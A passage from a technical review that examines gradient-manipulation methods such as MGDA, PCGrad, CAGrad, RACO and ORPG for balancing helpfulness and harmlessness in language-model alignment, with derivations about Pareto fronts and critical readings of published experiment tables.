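In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weights as well. They trained small translation models from English into French and one other language: Chinese, German or Romanian. For each language pair, they mapped the weighted-sum front with 54 models, using nine sampling ratios and six learning rates. MGDA, PCGrad and the other methods produced models on this front, but none beyond it. In most runs, the weights the methods assigned barely changed during training.

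With Romanian, which had only 610,320 training examples, a weighted sum with sampling shares near 30% and 70% did best on both languages. The specialised methods kept nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on test data. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum, ran at a similar speed and improved both translations.

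Xin and colleagues also collected the conflicting results on CelebA. The next table shows average error rates.

| Study | Weighted sum | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62% | 8.25% | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95% | 8.69% |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1% | 9.78% | 9.07% |
| Xin and colleagues, test data | 9.23% | 9.53% | 9.35% |
| Xin and colleagues, validation data | 8.73% | 9.24% | 8.89% |

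MGDA's error varies more between studies than error varies between methods within the two 2022 studies. Xin and colleagues suspect poor tuning. They also note that many published figures look like validation results, which are too optimistic when researchers also use the validation data to pick the model. In their translation trials, trying only three learning rates could change a result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

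These experiments don't refute Hu and colleagues' theorem. Each translation trial had two tasks, and with two tasks the linear network never produces a dent. Neither the translation trials nor Kurin and colleagues' tests included CAGrad. Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning open. Kurin and colleagues tested it with a fully shared network, but each of their tasks scored a different robot behaviour. In language model alignment, both objectives score the same response, which allows a more direct argument.

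### Why random responses fill the dents

A language model already samples its responses. If the three pairs of scores at the start of this section belonged to three responses to one prompt, the model could give the (1, 0) response half the time and the (0, 1) response the other half. It would average 0.5 on both objectives and beat the balanced response.

The same reasoning works with a KL penalty. Let π be any policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over responses, and let

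Jᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Mixing two policies π and π′ in the proportions t and 1 − t gives another policy. Its expected reward is the same mixture of their expected rewards, and its KL penalty is at most the mixture of their penalties. For every objective,

Jᵢ(tπ + (1 − t)π′) ≥ tJᵢ(π) + (1 − t)Jᵢ(π′).

The mixed policy therefore scores at least as well as the corresponding point on the straight line between the scores of π and π′, so the Pareto front has no dents. The supporting hyperplane theorem then implies that every Pareto optimal policy maximises w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ for some non-negative weights that sum to one.

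The formula behind DPO, with the weighted sum of the rewards in place of r, gives the best policy for each set of weights:

π_w(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(x, y)/β) / Z_w(x).

Substituting this into the weighted objective gives

Σ wᵢJᵢ(π) = β E[log Z_w(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_w).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π = π_w and negative otherwise, so each set of weights has exactly one best policy. These policies make up the whole Pareto front. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses a general penalty instead of KL in the weighted objective, and the argument that the front has no dents holds for any penalty that is convex in the policy.

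Suppose MGDA trains such an unrestricted policy with exact gradients and converges while every response still has a positive probability. Its final weights α and 1 − α make the combined gradient zero, which happens only at the policy π_w with those weights. Training with these weights from the start would have the same optimum. So in this case MGDA can't reach a policy that a weighted sum cannot, even though its weights may change during training.

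Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result without the penalty. In problems with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and policies that may act at random, the achievable expected rewards form a convex set, so every Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some weighted sum. Lu and colleagues include both sources that *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* cites for its claim among their examples of the opposite view. The set of achievable rewards can have dents if policies must be deterministic, but language models normally sample their responses.

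Zhong and colleagues state a version for language models that covers RLHF with a KL penalty, DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Their theorem assumes that the model can represent every distribution over responses and that training reaches the best value for every set of weights. They describe these assumptions as easy to satisfy, but this is doubtful because their method adjusts the model through a small number of added parameters. They also report convex fronts in their experiments. The runs with weighted sums are weak evidence of convexity, because a fully optimised weighted sum misses any points inside a dent in the front.

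The argument also applies to DPO, with logits in place of probabilities. The margin m is the difference between two response logits, up to a constant, and the loss −log σ(βm) is convex in m. If the model can set every logit freely, the DPO losses also have a convex Pareto front.

A weighted sum gives all reversed pairs the same margin, while PCGrad and MGDA may leave them with different margins. Suppose two reversed pairs have βm = 0 and βm = 2. The helpfulness losses add up to 0.82 and the safety losses to 2.82. Moving both pairs to βm = 1 lowers the totals to 0.63 and 2.63, so the starting point isn't Pareto optimal. But if each batch contains only one pair, PCGrad and MGDA make no update from that point.

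### Fixed weights without a KL penalty

Even when every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, the right weights may be hard to find. In the earlier lock-picking example, the instructions scored 3 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, the general explanation scored 2 on both, and the refusal scored 0 and 3. Without a KL penalty, the general explanation maximises the weighted sum when the helpfulness weight is between ⅓ and ⅔, and the instructions do when it is higher. A model that gives the general explanation half the time and the instructions half the time is also Pareto optimal, but it maximises the weighted sum only when the helpfulness weight is exactly ⅔, and at that weight every other mixture of the two responses does equally well.

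A KL penalty turns this jump into a gradual change. The table shows how often the best policy gives the instructions when the reference model gives all three responses equally often.

| Helpfulness weight | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 100% | 100% |

With β = 0.05, a small change in the weights still has a large effect, so a coarse search could miss the policies between 2% and 88%. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in general reinforcement learning, where almost all weights select a policy at a corner of the front. They remedy this by adding a strongly concave term to the rewards, and the KL penalty in RLHF is one such term.

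The argument also depends on scoring each objective by its average reward. A developer may prefer a model that always gives a mediocre but acceptable answer to one that alternates between dangerous instructions and refusals, even if the second model has higher average scores. Expected rewards don't capture that preference, and changing their gradients doesn't add it, so the developer would have to change the rewards or use a different objective.

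### When the network limits the policy

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* also argues that a language model's parameters affect its objectives in a highly non-convex way. This non-convexity alone doesn't create a dent in the set of achievable expected rewards. With two responses and one logit z, the probability σ(z) of the first response is not concave in z, but the achievable expected rewards still form a straight line. A dent appears only if the network can't represent some of the policies that would fill it.

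Suppose a model has only one adjustable number z, its tendency to answer. It answers a harmless prompt with probability σ(z + 1) and a harmful one with probability σ(z − 1). Helpfulness is the chance that it answers the harmless prompt, and safety is the chance that it refuses the harmful one. At z = 0, both are 0.73, and maximizing their equally weighted sum gives this point.

If we swap the probabilities so that the model is more likely to answer the harmful prompt, both scores are 0.27 at z = 0 and the whole front bends inward. Every weighted sum is then highest when the model always answers both prompts or always refuses both. PCGrad and MGDA stay at whatever value of z they start from, including z = 0, because changing z always helps one objective and hurts the other. Choosing at random between a model that always answers and one that always refuses would score 0.5 on both objectives.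 A model that could treat the prompts separately would score 1 on both.

This dent comes from a parameter-level conflict, and adding capacity can remove it, as it does in Hu and colleagues' network. A large language model has far more freedom than this example, but training only the few added parameters of a small adapter leaves less freedom. An output-level conflict in expected rewards creates a trade-off but no dent.

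### Where RACO converges

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* proves where its version of CAGrad, called RACO, ends up. The user chooses weights wᵢ, which define a weighted loss L_w = Σ wᵢLᵢ with gradient g₀. Each update moves against

g₀ + c‖g₀‖u,

where u is the correction direction, with a length of at most 1, and c is below 1. Suppose each loss has a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, ℓᵢ, and the step size η is at most 1/Σ wᵢℓᵢ. Then every step satisfies

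L_w(new) ≤ L_w(old) − ½η(1 − c²)‖g₀‖².

The DPO loss can't fall below zero, so the total decrease is limited and ‖g₀‖ must approach zero. The smallest ‖g₀‖² over the first T steps is at most 2L_w(start)/(η(1 − c²)T). If the parameters converge, their limit is therefore a stationary point of L_w, and so Pareto stationary.

The theorem guarantees that RACO respects the user's weights, but it also means that RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the same weighted loss, L_w, is zero. L_w can have several of these stationary points, so ordinary gradient descent may still reach a different one.

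The proof doesn't depend on how RACO chooses u. A random correction of the same length would have the same guarantee, so the theorem isn't evidence that resolving conflicts helps. The bound on the number of steps is lowest at c = 0, which is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. It is 1.2 times as high at c = 0.4 and 2.8 times as high at c = 0.8, although actual training may take fewer steps than the bound. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while the algorithm estimates them from small batches.

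Another theorem in the paper shows that RACO's cap on the correction weights can make CAGrad faster than the uncapped version when there are two objectives. The theorem does not compare capped CAGrad with the weighted sum. A small example in the paper includes capped CAGrad, uncapped CAGrad and the weighted sum. It uses two prompts, each with a reversed pair, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted loss starts at 0.46.

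| Update rule | Weighted loss after 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 0.39 | 0.22 |

RACO leads after one step, but its correction points nearly along g₀ (cosine 0.98), so it mainly makes the step longer. After 100 steps, ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum is ahead and has nearly reached the lowest possible loss in this example, 0.199. RACO's later slowdown fits the earlier result for a single reversed pair, where the correction cuts the speed by a factor of 1 − c.

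### Different paths, speed and automatic weights

Real training rarely reaches the optimum that these arguments describe. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) warns that training with different weights may lead to similar local maxima. It therefore trains several policies together, with an objective that rewards them for covering different parts of the front. A gradient-manipulation method could also take a path to a better solution than the weighted sum finds, but none of the theorems here guarantees this.

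Speed matters too, because developers stop training before it converges. In DPO, a pair on which the objectives agree has no finite optimum, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A method that improves both objectives sooner can therefore produce a better model on a fixed training budget, even if the weighted sum would eventually do as well. An experiment would have to tune the learning rate for each method to separate this advantage from the effect of a longer step. It would also have to let the weighted sum use the time saved by not computing separate gradients.

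Automatic weights could save a developer some of the 54 training runs that Xin and colleagues needed for each front. But, as *SURF* (2026) notes, methods like MGDA typically return a single Pareto stationary solution per run rather than one that matches a stated preference. RACO accepts a preference, but then the user has to supply the weights again.

Setting the weights automatically also doesn't require separate gradients. Lu and Jiang's COVER method adjusts the reward weights during training based on the covariance between each reward and the training signal.

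## What happened when they were tried in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Testing whether conflict handling helps requires two training runs that differ only in how they handle conflicting gradients. Most trials in RLHF also change the weight on each reward or which responses the model learns from, and either change alone can raise the scores. Almost all the scores below come from the reward models used in training, so they may partly reflect flaws in those models.

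### Normalised gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied MGDA to Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using PPO. The model could already follow instructions, and they trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They argue that plain MGDA works badly here because it gives both objectives the same gain and favours the one with the shorter gradient, even if that objective has almost converged. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by a power of its length,

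ĝᵢ = gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ᵖ,

and then moves along the shortest mixture of the rescaled gradients. They prove that the gain for objective i is proportional to ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ when both weights are strictly between 0 and 1. A larger p therefore favours the objective with the longer gradient.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
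| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Fast RL is an earlier method that updates the weights of the two rewards during training. The trade-off between the objectives can be strong, since the model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts.

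GAPO with p = 1 beat plain MGDA on both objectives and both test sets. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference like 7.34 against 7.48 is noise. Oddly, on the HH-RLHF test set, the model trained on helpfulness alone scored 9.44 for helpfulness, lower than every run in the table that adjusted weights or gradients to train on both objectives. None of the models were trained on HH-RLHF, so these scores partly measure how well each model generalised to new prompts.

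With two objectives and p = 1, MGDA always gives the gradients equal weights because they have the same length. The update is half the sum of the unit-length gradients, whether or not they conflict. The improvement over plain MGDA therefore comes from normalising the gradients, not from searching for the shortest mixture.

The case p = 2 also has a simple form. The rescaled gradients have lengths 1/‖g₁‖ and 1/‖g₂‖, which replaces t by 1/t in the earlier formula for MGDA. The result is

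R = (t + k)/(1 + kt),

which is the formula for PCGrad. When the gradients conflict, GAPO with p = 2 therefore moves in the same direction as PCGrad, though by a different distance. When they agree, PCGrad leaves the plain sum alone, while GAPO can still change its direction.

GPT-4o also compared the trained models with the original model, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial prompts for harmlessness. GAPO did much better with p = 1, which gives equal weights to unit-length gradients, than with p = 2, which is closer to PCGrad.

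The trial is harder to interpret because a formula in the appendix applies the weights that MGDA finds for the normalised gradients to the original, unnormalised losses. If the code follows this formula, GAPO with p = 1 gives each loss a weight of ½ at every step, which is just an equally weighted sum. The main table has no run with a fixed, equally weighted sum to compare with GAPO.

Li and colleagues also save memory by computing gradients only for the model's last layer, which turns a vector of internal activations into logits. For two tokens, the inner product of the last-layer gradients equals the inner product of their logit gradients times the inner product of their activation vectors. This measure reflects disagreement at the output but not interference in earlier layers. The ratio of the two gradients' lengths may also differ from the ratio computed over the whole network.

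A second version, P-GAPO, lets the user choose weights λ₁ and λ₂ and moves along

d = λ₁ g₁/‖g₁‖ + λ₂ g₂/‖g₂‖.

P-GAPO contains no MGDA step and no test for conflict. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it makes the lower-weighted objective worse whenever the gradients are more than about 104 degrees apart. Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with PPO on a weighted sum of the rewards, using helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

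The same weights are not equivalent in the two methods, because a weighted sum also depends on the scale of each reward. Rescaling the rewards to vary equally before summing them would have made the comparison closer.

### The cost of separate gradients

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) argues that MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad are computationally infeasible for large language models. Comparing n gradients with d entries each takes on the order of n²d operations. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, the paper estimates 10¹² operations, compared with 10 for its own method, PAMA.

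By the standards of language model training, 10¹² operations is a small amount of computation. As a rule of thumb, training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, so 10¹² operations would train a model of that size on about 17 tokens. With two objectives, comparing the gradients takes about as much computation as training on one token.

Storing the gradients and running an extra backward pass for each objective takes more memory and compute. One gradient for 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which matters on the single 48-gigabyte GPU that He and Maghsudi used. But they trained their 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the gradients they would have had to store and compare were far shorter than 7 billion entries. They did not run full-gradient MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad to test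 the claim that these methods need more memory and compute.

Fang and colleagues ran PCGrad and CAGrad on the full gradients of a model with 4 billion parameters. Their own method, ORPG, also compares full gradients. In a mathematics experiment, 100 training steps with ORPG took 21.9 hours on eight H200 GPUs. A step took 789 seconds on average, with 474 spent updating the model and most of the rest spent generating and scoring responses. Each update needed separate gradients for two rewards and a penalty. Even if this tripled the update time, training on one combined loss would have shortened the step by only about 40%. The extra time is substantial, but it doesn't make the methods infeasible at this scale.

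### Learning only from responses that suit every objective

PAMA avoids gradient comparisons by working with advantages. The objectives' gradients for a single sampled response y lie on one line, so finding their shortest mixture requires only the advantages Aᵢ:

minimise (c₁A₁ + c₂A₂)², with non-negative c₁ and c₂ that add up to one.

If the advantages have opposite signs, a suitable mixture is zero. If both are positive, the shortest mixture is the smaller of the two. He and Maghsudi also set negative advantages to zero, a change to PPO that they call Noon, for "no negative". Applied to each sampled response, the two steps together give the combined advantage

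A(y) = max(0, min(A₁(y), A₂(y))).

The model therefore learns only from responses that are better than average on every objective.

In the earlier example with a full answer, a refusal and a safe, useful answer, the helpfulness advantages are 0.47, −0.53 and 0.27, and the safety advantages are −0.54, 0.46 and 0.36. PAMA's combined advantages are 0, 0 and 0.27. The resulting update to the logits is (−0.012, −0.012, 0.024), which has exactly the same direction as the plain sum's update and about 39% of its length. If the safety rewards were twice as large, the plain sum would favour the refusal, but PAMA's update would stay the same.

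PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad choose one pair of weights for a whole batch, whereas PAMA can ignore one response and learn from another. PAMA can therefore remove disagreements between objectives that a batch gradient averages away.

But it also discards useful information. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.2). The average reward is 0.4 on each objective. The first two responses are each above average on one objective and below on the other, and the third is below average on both. PAMA gives all three a combined advantage of zero and stops learning. Yet making the third response less likely would raise both averages, up to 0.5 if the model never gave it.

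The model in this example is not Pareto stationary, although He and Maghsudi present a theorem that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. Their proof treats the policy as a single number, so it does not cover the case where several responses compete for probability and their gradients point in different directions.

They tested PAMA with objectives such as sentiment, humour, harmlessness and response length. The next table shows rewards on test prompts.

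| Method | GPT-2, sentiment | GPT-2, length | LLaMA-2 7B, harmlessness | LLaMA-2 7B, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.62 | 1.23 | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA-UB | 1.47 | 1.19 | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| PAMA | 2.32 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 3.14 |

A GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters learned to write film reviews that were both positive and long. PAMA did best on both objectives, and eight runs with different random seeds support this result. On GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, PAMA improved both humour and length, while the weighted sum improved mainly length. The runs on the two larger models used only one seed each.

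On LLaMA-2, PAMA produced the most harmless responses but also the shortest, even though length was one of its objectives. Its length reward corresponds to about 440 characters, compared with 750 for the weighted sum and 1,270 for MGDA-UB. No method was better than another on both objectives. He and Maghsudi nevertheless describe the result as a favourable trade-off for PAMA.

The MGDA-UB baseline is named after Sener and Koltun's version of MGDA that needs less computation. In this trial, it uses the same calculation on advantages as PAMA but keeps the negative ones. The main difference between the two is whether the model learns from worse-than-average responses. He and Maghsudi don't report a weighted sum trained without negative advantages, so PAMA's gains could come from removing them from PPO and not from how PAMA combines the objectives.

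### How often the gradients conflicted

The clearest evidence on conflict handling comes from Fang and colleagues, who switched parts of their method on and off. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with a helpfulness reward, a harmlessness reward and no KL penalty. The prompts were 50,978 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the model wrote four responses to each.

ORPG applies PCGrad's projection when the gradients conflict. Unlike PCGrad, it also changes the update when they agree, because a long gradient can still dominate a short one. It first computes a more balanced direction,

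v = g₁/√‖g₁‖ + g₂/√‖g₂‖,

and rescales v to the length of g₁ + g₂. It then mixes this vector with the plain sum, giving it a weight of α = 0.25 cos φ, and rescales the result to the length of the plain sum. If g₂ is four times as long as g₁, the two contributions have a ratio of 4 in the plain sum and 2 in v. With a cosine of 0.6, α is 0.15, and ORPG's ratio is about 3.5.

The comparison also included Aligned-MTL, a 2023 multi-task method that makes the gradients perpendicular and equally long before combining them. All the rules started from the same separately clipped objectives. The scores are averages over prompts from Alpaca, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

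| Update rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 ± 0.073 | 6.695 ± 0.085 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 ± 0.062 | 6.710 ± 0.032 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 ± 0.002 | 6.626 ± 0.002 |
| Aligned-MTL | 5.065 ± 0.002 | 6.501 ± 0.005 |
| Balancing agreeing gradients only | 5.563 ± 0.0006 | 6.859 ± 0.001 |
| Balancing and projection (ORPG) | 5.589 ± 0.0004 | 6.904 ± 0.001 |

The gradients never conflicted in either set of runs, so PCGrad never projected anything and was identical to the plain sum. The small differences in PCGrad's favor, 0.019 and 0.015, are therefore noise.

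| Update rule | Mean cosine, steps 1–33 | Steps 34–66 | Steps 67–100 | Conflicts in steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.523 | 0% |
| PCGrad | 0.690 | 0.616 | 0.522 | 0% |
| Balancing only | 0.661 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 12.5% |
| ORPG | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.265 | 19.1% |

Conflicts appeared only in the last third of training, and only in the runs that balanced agreeing gradients. Over all of training, ORPG projected the gradients in 6.5% of updates. Falling cosines between the gradients are expected as a model approaches the Pareto front, where further progress on one objective increasingly worsens the other. The runs with more conflicts scored higher, so a low conflict rate isn't a sign of successful training.

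The choice of prompts probably explains why conflicts were so rare. Alpaca consists mostly of harmless requests, and a good answer to a harmless request usually scores well on both objectives. Prompts from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more often, were used only for evaluation. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how PCGrad would affect training on such prompts.

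Balancing raised helpfulness by 0.370 and harmlessness by 0.164 over the plain sum. Adding the projection raised them by another 0.026 and 0.045. About 93% of ORPG's gain in helpfulness and 78% of its gain in harmlessness therefore came from balancing, which it applies when the gradients agree. The projection's contribution is small, but it is larger than the spread between the runs with balancing.

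### Why balancing helped

It is less clear why balancing made such a difference. In the example above, where one gradient is four times as long as the other, ORPG turns the update by only about one degree, which has the same effect as giving the reward with the shorter gradient 13% more weight relative to the other. When the gradients are equally long, ORPG changes nothing.

Balancing the gradients more did not consistently help. Aligned-MTL equalises the gradients completely and did worse than the plain sum on both objectives. CAGrad, which shifts the update towards the objective that gains least, also brought no improvement. Fang and colleagues then varied the maximum mixing weight in their own method. Halving it from 0.25 to 0.125 gave 5.482 for helpfulness and 6.806 for harmlessness, which kept over 70% of the helpfulness gain over PCGrad. Raising it to 0.5 gave 5.554 and 6.862.

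Such a large effect from such a small turn suggests that balancing caused some other change in training. Mainly around steps 60 to 80, ORPG's training rewards pulled away from those of the methods that combine rewards or advantages. The balanced runs may have reached a better kind of response then, and the other runs might have reached it too if they had continued past 100 steps. A longer run of the plain sum would test this.

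ORPG's average helpfulness on the 8,211 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF had a standard deviation of only 0.0001 across three training runs, which needs an explanation. Each evaluation sampled a fresh response to every prompt. If sampling were the only source of variation, the score for a typical prompt would have to vary by only about 0.01 between responses. The models may have settled on a narrow style that the reward models rated highly. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective discouraged this, and Fang and colleagues did not use an independent judge.

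The experiments also kept both reward weights at 1 throughout. A plain sum with weights such as 1.13 and 1 might match the gain from balancing without needing separate gradients. The experiments didn't include a comparison with tuned fixed weights, which was the most important comparison in multi-task learning because such weights often removed the advantage of more complicated methods.

### When one objective has priority

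Fang and colleagues also trained the model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. Correctness had priority, so when the gradients conflicted, ORPG changed only the length gradient, using a one-sided projection like SafeGrad's. The next table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems when the model could use up to 8,192 tokens.

| Update rule | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
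|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.52% ± 0.70 | 3,165 |
| Plain sum | 66.04% ± 0.14 | 2,400 |
| One-sided projection only | 66.15% ± 0.19 | 2,448 |
| Balancing only | 65.46% ± 0.55 | 2,457 |
| Balancing and projection (ORPG) | 66.66% ± 0.26 | 2,554 |

The plain sum alone shortened the responses by 24% without losing accuracy. Adding the projection to it changed accuracy by 0.11 percentage points, less than the spread between runs. Adding the projection to balancing raised accuracy by 1.20 points. One explanation is that balancing doesn't account for priorities and can strengthen the length objective whenever that objective's gradient is the shorter one. The projection would then mostly correct a problem that balancing had introduced.

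The gap between ORPG and other reinforcement learning methods was much wider. GRPO reached 60.69%, and two methods that normalise the rewards separately, GDPO and GD²PO, reached 59.35% and 60.26%. All three also gave much shorter responses, at about 1,400 to 1,600 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, they were more accurate than ORPG, at 51% to 52% against 47%.

The update rule can't explain most of this gap, because the plain sum also beat these methods by more than 5 points at the full length. A more likely cause is how Fang and colleagues built the length objective for all the rules in the table. They compared lengths only among correct responses and gave incorrect ones a length advantage of zero, so a wrong answer was not rewarded for being short. This removes much of the conflict between the two objectives before any gradients are computed.

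### Combining rewards or advantages instead

GRPO adds the rewards for each response and then divides by the standard deviation of these sums within a group of responses to the same prompt. This can erase differences in how much better one response is than another. Suppose a group has two responses, and the first beats the second by one point on helpfulness while both are equally safe. The normalised advantages are 1 and −1. If the first response is also one point safer, the summed rewards differ by 2, but the normalised advantages are still 1 and −1.

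GDPO keeps the two cases distinct by normalising the rewards separately, which gives advantages of ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second. GD²PO goes further by filtering out advantages that disagree between rewards and reweighting the prompt groups. Fang and colleagues tested all three methods on helpfulness and harmlessness with the same training prompts.

| Method | What it combines | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
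|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Rewards | 5.107 ± 0.028 | 6.411 ± 0.038 |
| GDPO | Normalised advantages | 5.174 ± 0.005 | 6.435 ± 0.047 |
| GD²PO | Filtered advantages | 5.168 ± 0.005 | 6.458 ± 0.013 |
| Plain sum | Separately clipped objectives | 5.193 ± 0.073 | 6.695 ± 0.085 |
| ORPG | Rebalanced gradients | 5.589 ± 0.0004 | 6.904 ± 0.001 |

Separate normalisation brought a small gain in helpfulness over GRPO. The filter in GD²PO made almost no further difference, even though some responses had conflicting advantages for it to filter. A response can be better than average on one reward and worse on the other even when the two rewards' gradients over the whole batch don't conflict, so a gradient conflict rate of zero doesn't rule out conflicting advantages.

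ORPG scored 0.446 higher on harmlessness than GD²PO, the best of the three other methods on that measure. The plain sum of separately clipped objectives already achieved 0.237 of this gain, more than half. The plain sum differs from GDPO in both its clipping and its scaling of the advantages, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two changes, neither of which involves gradient manipulation.

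*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* changes the reward weights during training. Fang and colleagues didn't include this method among their baselines. The closest evidence comes from the trial by Li and colleagues, which tested Fast RL, another method that adapts the reward weights. Fast RL was less helpful and slightly more harmless than plain MGDA on PKU-SafeRLHF, and better on both objectives on HH-RLHF. MGDA's separate gradients therefore brought no clear benefit over changing the reward weights.

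Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated PCGrad more directly in a robotics trial, *One Policy, Many Styles*. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk in a given direction while following a user's preferences for five qualities, such as low energy use and smooth movement. All the objectives score the same movements, much as helpfulness and safety score the same response. They combined the objectives at four stages of PPO and trained three models for each. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a model's solutions dominate, so higher values mean better coverage of the trade-offs.

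| What the method combines | Hypervolume | Walking task reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.316 ± 0.016 | 0.761 ± 0.014 | 7.4% |
| Advantages | 0.109 ± 0.011 | 0.409 ± 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Separately clipped losses | 0.103 ± 0.007 | 0.414 ± 0.017 | 7.9% |
| Gradients of those losses, with PCGrad | 0.104 ± 0.016 | 0.393 ± 0.027 | 8.4% |

The last two rows start from the same losses and differ only in PCGrad's projection. PCGrad had no clear advantage on any of the three measures, and the robot fell slightly more often with it. The stage at which the objectives were combined mattered far more, but its effect depended on the setting. In a second simulator, combining rewards gave the lowest hypervolume, 0.238, compared with 0.298 for advantages and 0.290 for losses. The trial tested movement, not language, but it shows that PCGrad isn't necessarily useful just because six objectives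 share an output.

PCGrad may be more useful when the objectives apply to different parts of a response. In *MCPDisCo*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to use external tools, with one reward for reasoning quality and another for correct tool calls. They applied the first reward only to the reasoning tokens and the second only to the tool calls and final answer, then used PCGrad on the two gradients. Because the objectives act on different output logits, any conflict between the gradients has to come from the shared weights, as in a network with separate task heads.

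On a benchmark of tasks with real tools, the model's success rate rose from 15.79% to 26.32%. This compares the full method with the untrained model, so the rise includes the benefit of reinforcement learning itself and of assigning the rewards to separate tokens. Du and colleagues report that the projection also contributes, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

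## What happened when they were tried in direct preference optimization?

In DPO, the objectives label a fixed set of response pairs, so researchers can count the reversed pairs before training starts. This makes the trials easier to interpret than those in RLHF, where the model keeps producing new responses. RACO adapts CAGrad to DPO, and MGDA-Decoupled adapts MGDA.

### How RACO builds an update

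*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* gives each objective its own DPO loss. With the user's weights w₁ and w₂, the correction size c, and g₁ and g₂ again pointing in the directions that improve the objectives, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of response pairs and compute g₁ and g₂ on it.
2. Combine them with the user's weights: g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.
3. Run CAGrad's minimisation on this g₀ to find the correction weights p₁ and p₂, which add up to one. With two objectives, this only requires solving a quadratic equation.
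4. Cap each correction weight at the user's weight: p̃ᵢ = min(pᵢ, wᵢ).
5. Rescale the mixture p̃₁g₁ + p̃₂g₂ to length c‖g₀‖ and add it to g₀.

Without the fourth step, this is CAGrad with the user's weights in place of equal ones. The paper calls the capped version CAGrad-Clip and gives two reasons for the cap. First, gradients in a large language model are noisy, which makes the search for a correction unreliable. Second, unequal weights cause what the paper calls over-correction, because CAGrad favours the objective that gains least from g₀, which is often the one the user cares about less.

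In the earlier example with two prompts and weights of 0.05 and 0.95, CAGrad gives the first objective 69% of the correction. The cap lowers that objective's correction weight to 0.05 and leaves the other at 0.31, so the first objective's share falls to 14%.

The cap also removes protection for the low-weight objective. In the same example, that objective's loss starts at 1.41. One step of uncapped CAGrad lowers it to 1.39 and also lowers the other loss. The weighted sum raises it to 1.47, and RACO, though it follows the user's weights here, raises it further, to 1.51.

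As on a single reversed pair, the cap has no effect when CAGrad puts all its correction weight on one objective. For gradients of equal length ‖g‖ and w₁ > w₂, the minimisation in step 3 puts all the correction on objective 2 whenever

w₁ − w₂ ≥ c‖g₀‖/‖g‖.

With c = 0.4 and conflicting gradients, this holds at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and at 0.65 and 0.35. At equal weights, both correction weights are ½ and the cap doesn't change them. The cap can therefore have an effect in these settings only when the gradients differ in length or agree. In the paper's tests on summaries, it improved results most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which the researchers attribute to large differences in gradient length.

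### Summaries that are good or short

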